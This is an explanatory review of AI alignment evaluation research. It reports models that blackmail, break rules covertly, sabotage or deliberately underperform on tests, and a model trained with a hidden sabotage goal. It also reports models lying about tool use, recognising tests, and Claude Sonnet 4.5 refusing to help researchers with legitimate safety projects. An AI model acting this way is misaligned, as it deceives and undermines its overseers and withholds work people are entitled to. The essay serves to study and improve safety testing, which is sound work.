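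Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while running them on particular models, including Opus 4.5, so these rates do not estimate how often the models would misbehave in general. This adjustment was adaptive overfitting in the opposite direction, because it fitted the test to the models' weaknesses. Fresh scenarios of the same kind would probably produce fewer failures.

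### Teaching with documents

Anthropic also tried training material without user conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other texts about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that follow it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model, which has only been through pretraining, on these documents. They then trained it on ordinary chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation.

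A large set of documents that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The 19% in the advice experiment is a separate result, an average over three tests.) The stories did not involve blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. In a separate series of experiments, the blackmail rate kept falling as the team increased the amount of text to about 350 million tokens.

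A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared factual recall of the constitution, answers to open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail rate across many experimental models. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to score better on the values questions and blackmail less often. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because more training text could improve all three measures separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

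The benefit persisted through some further training. The team prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of them trained on the documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own responses and receives rewards for good ones. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned than the others.

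### OpenAI's three runs

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less favourable result for another kind of document. Midtraining comes between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI tested whether earlier results from an outside research group would hold for a larger model with a more realistic training process.

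Those results came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions about AI safety, each with a scenario and a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Other language models then wrote documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI in a similar scenario chose one action or the other. They wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, and none for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook.

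They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and measured how often each chose the misaligned action:

| Training documents | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | 45% | 40% |
| AIs choosing the misaligned action | 51% | 40% |
| AIs choosing the aligned action | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs reduced the rate by 36 points on the questions they matched and by 34 points on the textbook questions, so close copies of the test explain very little of that improvement. The six-point effect of the documents about misaligned AIs did not appear on the textbook questions. But both sets of questions had the same author and the same two-choice format, so a good result on the textbook questions shows only that the improvement extends to similar questions.

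OpenAI used the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It compared three runs:

1. The first run trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that act well, about 340 million tokens.
2. The second trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that act badly.
3. The third skipped this stage.

All three models then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training to avoid obscuring the effect of the documents. The finished models were about equally capable.

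On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected: the first was the most aligned and the second was the least. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the others.

The order did not hold on seven tests of chat behaviour. One used real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and others tested for harmful advice, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's written rules. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples did about equally well on five of the seven. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on all seven.

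The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in two groups of tests with AI agents, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

The run with bad examples was a useful control. Without it, OpenAI could have compared the first and third models on the chat tests and concluded that stories about well-behaved AIs improve alignment. Stories about badly behaved AIs had a similar effect, so OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made alignment more prominent. It also warns that such training might make models better at recognising tests, which the experiment did not measure.

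### Why the two laboratories' results differ

Neither experiment is a replication of the other. Both used synthetic documents, but they differed in most other respects:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Scenarios in which an AI makes a good or bad choice |
| Largest amount of text | About 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens per run |
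| Models | Sonnet- and Haiku-class | Similar to o4-mini |
| Later training | General chat data, with harmlessness training in some experiments | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training |
| Control | No documents | No documents, or documents about bad behaviour |

The amount of text was nearly the same, so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. The content may matter more. Anthropic's documents describe one named character and the reasons for its values, and later chat training teaches the model to speak as that character. OpenAI's documents are about assorted fictional AIs, and nothing in the later training connects them with the assistant.

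Later training is another possible cause. Kutasov and colleagues found that their documents and their harmlessness training reinforced each other, and OpenAI's models had no harmlessness training. OpenAI's models did improve on all the chat tests except blackmail during reinforcement learning unrelated to safety, and this training had a larger effect than the documents.

The two laboratories' results are closest on blackmail, where their tests are most alike. OpenAI lightly adapted its blackmail test from the scenario that Anthropic uses, and documents about good behaviour did help on it. The two experiments would look more contradictory than they are if Anthropic had measured only blackmail and OpenAI only the average over its agent tests. A researcher could test whether the content of Anthropic's documents produces the benefit by adding OpenAI's control, which would mean training one model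 on the same quantity of text about AIs that violate the constitution.

### Anti-scheming training and its held-out tests

In an earlier experiment, Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, sabotaging work or deliberately doing badly on a test (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). The monthly research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarises the method and results.

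The researchers created about 950 synthetic situations that gave a model an incentive to break rules secretly. They collected responses from models with anti-scheming rules in the prompt, kept the responses that showed good behaviour and good reasoning, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on them with the rules removed. They then used reinforcement learning. Anthropic later removed its temporary instructions in the same way.

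The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, a much wider range than three honeypot scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some covert actions remained in five evaluations for o3 and in four for o4-mini.

The trained models' written reasoning also more often included remarks about possibly being in a test. The researchers edited this reasoning to find out whether the remarks affected the models' behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that removing them raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests.

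A rough calculation suggests that test recognition doesn't explain the whole drop. In the first of these experiments, the remarks cut covert actions by a little under half. If training had only made o3 recognise every test, and recognition had the same effect everywhere, the rate would have fallen from 13.0% to about 7%, but it fell to 0.4%. The calculation isn't conclusive, because editing the written reasoning may not remove awareness that the model never expressed, so the full effect of recognition could be larger.

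Two further experiments tested how robust the training was. When the researchers gave a trained model more reinforcement learning on other capabilities, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. They also trained o4-mini to pursue a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor model, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model then suppressed the goal in most situations, but still gave misaligned responses 36% of the time when communicating with "trusted allies".

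## Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations before release

Honeypots and similar scenarios can reveal that a model is willing to misbehave, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often users create such situations. OpenAI has tried to estimate these rates before release by replaying old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

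1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to the sampled message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the team adds to its list of known kinds.
4. A language model grades the replies for each kind on the list, using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
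5. After release, the team grades real replies with the same instructions and compares the two rates.

The sample has roughly the same mix of subjects as ordinary traffic, so the forecast needs no correction for prevalence.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business customers, developers' own applications, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The "actual" rates below therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

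### Which problems will grow

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common with the new model. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

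A developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses on the large changes were ties. No model produced any extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so they gave no prediction for that category, and the study counted this as wrong. That is reasonable, since a test on which every model scores zero doesn't help in choosing between models. But without the ties, the result is nine out of ten against seven out of ten, which is much less impressive.

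Both methods used real conversations and differed mainly in how they selected them. A new model can stop failing on the difficult prompts that OpenAI selected while still failing on others. On requests for help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, but in actual use it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The study didn't include synthetic prompts in this comparison, so they might have done better or worse than the difficult ones.

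### Forecasts and last time's rates

Predicting the rate of misbehaviour is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts (20 for each of three releases). The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

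These figures sound better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and actual rates. Simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2 gives 0.87, and a median error of about 1.5 as well. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in bad replies per 100,000:

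| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, which no one could have done from the previous model's rate. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool for arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21, whereas the previous model's rate was off by a factor of about three.

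Overall, the simulation's forecasts were not significantly better than simply using the previous rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but it was worse on average by the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen beforehand. That score gives most weight to errors in common categories, so a few of those categories largely determined the result. Even without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored about the same.

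The simulation can still reveal a problem that the previous model didn't have, which the previous rates can't do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is the only such case so far, and they established it in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, they concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases.

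### When the team made its forecasts

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them publicly before it knew the results. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

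Once they had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures for the baselines. One was a copying error that had made the previous rate of fabricated facts look much too low (74 instead of 267.7). Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The table gives the p-value at each stage, roughly the probability of so large an advantage for the simulation if the two methods were equally good:

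| Forecasts | Against previous rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline. The final advantage over the difficult prompts is just significant at the usual 0.05 level, but Williams and colleagues decline to call it confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the data. With only nine categories, the test could also have missed a real advantage.

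### Changed prompts or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does. OpenAI could separate these causes after the release by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, the old ones with GPT-5.2 and the new ones with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then a product of two factors:

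forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / actual rate)

The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the effect of changed prompts. The second compares a simulation with real use on conversations from the same deployment, so it measures how closely the test environment matches real use. Both are forms of distribution shift, and they can partly cancel each other out.

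The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changed prompts can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the miss on calculator hacking, and the environment must explain the remaining factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but they have not yet shown this with another full set of forecasts.

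This result suggests that a team testing a safety policy can use perfectly realistic messages and still measure the wrong rate of misbehaviour if the test leaves out the product's real system prompt, search results or filters.

Tool use makes the original environment much harder to recreate faithfully. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex.

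A third model, the judge, then received one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They had tuned the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still find signs of simulation. But they also strengthened the judge between rounds, which makes the result more convincing.

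OpenAI has continued to use simulated coding sessions. In a run on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models.

### How often models notice a test

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it.

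| Measure | Real use | Constructed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

For the replayed conversations, the first figure was 5.1%, and all three were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The constructed tests included scenarios about scheming, coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, and ordinary coding and mathematics tests. The copy that classified transcripts seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users informally trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

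This comparison can't separate the form of a test from its subject, because a mathematics competition problem looks like a test however realistic the surrounding conversation is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so. In it, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, investigated whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research.

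The researchers started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and the software tools while another is tested. In Petri's basic form, the first model often invents suspiciously convenient tools and unconvincing results. The researchers inspected the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and rebuilt the environment to match. They then summarised tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code and ran them in the rebuilt environment. Because the tasks were now realistic, any remaining signs of a test had to come from the environment.

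Given one real and one constructed transcript, the best model picked out the constructed one 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. However, the models could still tell that the sabotage scenarios were constructed, often citing how unusually sensitive and high-stakes the situations were.

Better engineering can't easily remove this second kind of clue, because the task itself is rare in real use. Souly and colleagues argue that the clue matters less if a deployed model would be equally suspicious when given the same task. This argument works for rare requests that users do sometimes make, but it is weaker for scenarios that never occur outside tests, since there is no real behaviour to compare the results with.

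Petri can also go back and try a different approach when the tested model becomes suspicious. Counting only the final attempt would favour attempts in which the model was least suspicious, so Souly and colleagues also report averages over all attempts. Without visible reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%. With reasoning, the rates were 36.3% and 17.1%.

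The tests produced no confirmed sabotage, but both models often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 then refused, outside the tests, to help the institute's researchers with two of their own projects. Two cases can't show how often this happens in real work, but they confirm that a behaviour found in constructed scenarios also occurs there.

### Public conversations as a substitute

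Only a developer can replay its own users' conversations. To test whether outsiders could use public ones, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

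In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analysed a slightly different set of five models and 19 categories. They found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and actual rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the truth. A forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is precise enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to decide whether a model meets a specific limit.

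WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original conversations did not show this behaviour. They were much less reliable for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error over all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. Larger errors in these six categories are still unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

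Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and grading some categories depends on it. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, since a grader who can't see that the model was unsure has little evidence that it concealed anything.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found any fault in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, this ranking was almost identical to the Petri ranking (rank correlation 0.97), even though one came from ordinary conversations and the other from synthetic scenarios about serious misconduct. This may not be strong support for synthetic tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement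 about refusals, drive both scores. Newer models also tend to do better on both, which would produce a high correlation even if the tests had little else in common.

### Real prompts go out of date

WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and people's use of chatbots was already changing during that period. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) introduced a framework called LENS to measure the change. They sorted the English prompts by date into 12 equal groups and compared earlier groups with later ones using MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text. A score near 1 means the collections are very similar. Random samples from the whole period scored 0.96 on average, but samples from different times scored 0.54. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions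 about format.

Prompts differed even more by region. Those from different regions, such as California and Tokyo, had an average score of only 0.05, even though all were in English. A policy team that tests on real messages from one country could therefore face a serious distribution shift when it launches in another.

Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned three small models on prompts and replies from one group and compared them with models trained on data from the group being tested. The models trained on another group's data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, but that average combines three different experiments. When the data differed only in time, the models with older data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. Models lost about 88% of comparisons when their training data came from a different user group or region.

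The size of the shift doesn't explain this difference. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods (MAUVE 0.61), yet the losses were twice as high. Part of the reason may be that the winning models had trained on prompts from the same people who wrote the test prompts. The researchers excluded identical prompts, but heavy users often sent many variations on one template, so close copies could easily have remained. In the experiments on time, both models had trained on much of the same period, which would keep the difference between them small. None of these comparisons measured safety, so they are better evidence that prompts change than that safety policies fail as a result.

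In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may have contributed. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the latest ones would have been better. Drawing new conversations for each test also keeps the test set from becoming a development set.

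### Simulated users

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. Continuing the conversation would require another user message, and the real user's next message may not make sense after a different reply. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But many safety tests, including those for gradual signs of self-harm, depend on long conversations, in which developers often have a language model play the user.

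*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely 24 such simulators resemble real people. The researchers took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had a language model summarise what each user wanted, and gave that goal to the simulator. Another model described how the real and simulated users behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers and expressed themselves. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

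They measured the gap with a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. To find out how much of the gap was unavoidable, they also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals:

| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
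| UserLM-8b, trained on real conversations | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best simulator for coding, but its gap was still almost nine times the gap between real users. UserLM-8b had the smallest gap for writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A simple classifier given only descriptions of users' behaviour could distinguish real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

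For coding, Gemini's simulated users were too friendly. They often greeted the assistant, thanked it and said goodbye, and rarely gave the terse commands that real users give. A person in distress may be terse too, so a chatbot that does well with talkative, appreciative simulated users could do worse with real ones.

Some of the measured gap between real and simulated users may exist because they talked to different models. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a newer Qwen model, and people respond differently to different answers. This difference probably can't explain the formal greetings, but it makes the exact size of the gap uncertain.

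Checking a result with a second simulator may not help much either, because many simulators resemble each other far more than any resembles real users. The gap between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons. Mixing the two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, reduced the gap with real users on coding only from 0.246 to 0.226.

### Failures too rare to sample

Real conversations avoid these problems, but they contain few serious failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

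Even for failures above that limit, detecting a change in the rate requires a lot of data. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies about self-harm in roughly 5 of every 100,000 cases. If a new policy halved that rate, a team would have to grade about 940,000 replies under each of the old and new policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

A team can reduce this number by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a detector selects the riskiest 0.1% of traffic, and the chatbot fails in 4% of those conversations. These failures add 4 per 100,000 conversations to the overall rate. A sample of 10,000 conversations from the risky group would contain about 400 failures, enough for a precise estimate. As with OpenAI's 2022 classifier, the team would still need a large random sample of the remaining traffic. *Estimating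 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a related idea to replies, using importance sampling to make harmful replies to a given prompt artificially common and then giving each one less weight in the estimate.

Neither technique helps if the situation that triggers a failure has never occurred. Old conversations can't contain requests that depend on a tool no earlier model had, and users may try more ambitious tasks with a more capable model. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend constructed tests and red-teaming for severe, rare risks.

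Developers can still base constructed tests on real events. After a model in internal use caused several incidents, OpenAI paused the deployment and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI had also rebuilt its monitoring and worked on the model's alignment in other ways, so those changes may explain some of the improvement.

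## Keeping test data untouched: AILuminate's hidden prompts and a worked protocol

A constructed test for rare, severe risks loses much of its value once developers have tuned a system to its prompts. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, tries to prevent this by keeping the official prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark secret. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and unqualified legal or medical advice.

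### One pool, two sets of 12,000

Three contractors wrote roughly equal numbers of English prompts. They covered all the hazards evenly and wrote as two kinds of user, one who asks outright and one who offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Their contracts forbid them to license the prompts to anyone else. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from this pool, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. The official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate in.

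Developers can take four versions of the test, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains what they get back:

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Feedback to the developer | Publishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open models | Verdict on every prompt | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open models | Verdict on every prompt | No |
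| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private models | Verdict on every prompt | No |
| Official | 12,000 hidden | MLCommons' private models | Final grade report only | Yes |

*Technical Users* calls the demo prompts a sample of the official test, which would mean a tenth of the hidden set is public. The other two documents call them a sample of the practice set, so the first description is probably a mistake.

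Most grades compare a system's rate of unacceptable replies with that of a reference, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A system is "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference's, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference's. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, of 0.1% unacceptable replies. The grader is secret too, because a developer could otherwise install it as a filter and block every reply it would judge unacceptable.

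The rules also address gaming that hiding the prompts can't prevent. Developers may not study the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse those topics selectively. The system they advertise must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing practice scores or comparing results from different versions or languages.

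### What the secrecy secures

Because the prompts were split randomly between the two sets, a drop from the practice score to the official score would estimate adaptive overfitting directly, as in the Kaggle competitions. MLCommons says it balanced the sets so that a system should score similarly on both, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparison. A comparison would be informative because chance would rarely produce a gap of half a percentage point. For a chatbot with 2% unacceptable replies on both sets, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of only 0.18 points.

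The official prompts are not fully secret, because an official test runs online and sends all 12,000 to the developer's or host's servers. MLCommons asks developers not to record them because of the risk of contamination. According to a checklist of ways a benchmark can fail, in the appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' paper, MLCommons had not searched the internet for leaked prompts or included canaries, which are marker texts that make it possible to test whether a model has trained on the data. It planned to introduce new prompts periodically and compare scores on old and new ones.

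After its first official run, the set is therefore a holdout and no longer a sealed test set. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with school examinations. A person who sits the SAT, an American university entrance test, remembers little of it, but a company can log every prompt sent to its model. The US standards agency NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests by having vendors submit their algorithms and keeping the test images private, but developers of leading language models rarely hand over the weights.

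In 2026, Google and several partners tried a way around this, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

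1. One party rents a secure enclave, a cloud machine whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the cloud provider can't read it.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, and both sides check it.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the code, the enclave runs the test, and the agreed party receives the results.

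According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and AVERI never saw the model's weights. Some trust was still necessary, because AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, and the test ran on Google's cloud, with Google's own services signing and verifying the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence about whether the prompts and weights stayed private, not about how the model performed. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

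### Leaks through repeated scoring

Developers who test a model in an enclave can't see the prompts, but they still see the scores and can choose which to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best result. The best of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard errors better than its true performance. On AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, with a true violation rate of 2%, that is only a quarter of a percentage point. On a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, the best variant would appear to have a violation rate of 1.1%.

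MLCommons doesn't offer the official test on demand, which slows this down, but the appendix lists a strict cap on the number of runs as not adopted. The grade report also gives more information than a pass or fail would. If it contains only an overall grade and 12 hazard grades on a five-level scale, there are at most 5¹³ possible reports. By the counting argument used earlier, one such report can give as much information as 30 pass-or-fail answers.

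### What the secrecy costs

Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the grader to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many acceptable replies. Outsiders can't read the failed cases, so a developer with a poor grade for self-harm can't tell whether the chatbot or the grader was wrong. The grader makes the same errors on the reference models, which makes the relative grades fairer. But the limit for "Excellent" is absolute, so a flawless chatbot would miss that grade if the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 500.

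Keeping prompts secret also requires trust in the organisation that holds them. AILuminate tests products from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* acknowledges that the working group behind the benchmark includes people from those companies. Trask and colleagues say the prompts were not shared broadly within the group. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private while publishing its purpose, its methods and the evidence that it measures what it should. AILuminate does much of this, since its hazard definitions and grading scale are public.

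MLCommons (2026) cites an outside score from BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, which gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks. But BenchRisk awards longevity points partly for confidential practices, so a high score is weak evidence that those practices work. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the paper that introduced BenchRisk, says that testing the longevity estimates against experience will require more high-longevity benchmarks. The checklist in AILuminate's own paper also appears to be an early version of BenchRisk, which makes the score less independent than it sounds.

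The hidden set's most important limit is that it came from the same three suppliers as the practice set. Each supplier wrote about a third of each set. A chatbot that has learned to recognise a supplier's style will do well on both, so its practice and official scores will agree. Suppliers could also write some prompts as variants of one seed, and Ghosh and colleagues don't mention keeping such variants in the same set. In the notation of the first section, the hidden set can reveal D − S but not S − R.

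Results depend on the prompts used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but that all the models tested were less safe when given jailbreak prompts. The hidden prompts also don't come from real users, and the appendix lists a comparison with prompts from actual use as not adopted.

During 2026, MLCommons has been building a system to replace prompts when measurements show they no longer distinguish between chatbots. It also plans to recruit a wider range of authors, from volunteers to hired specialists, and to record who wrote each prompt and why. New authors could make the prompts less alike in style. Replacing prompts that every system handles well makes a test harder over time, so MLCommons plans to track the difficulty of the whole set as prompts change.

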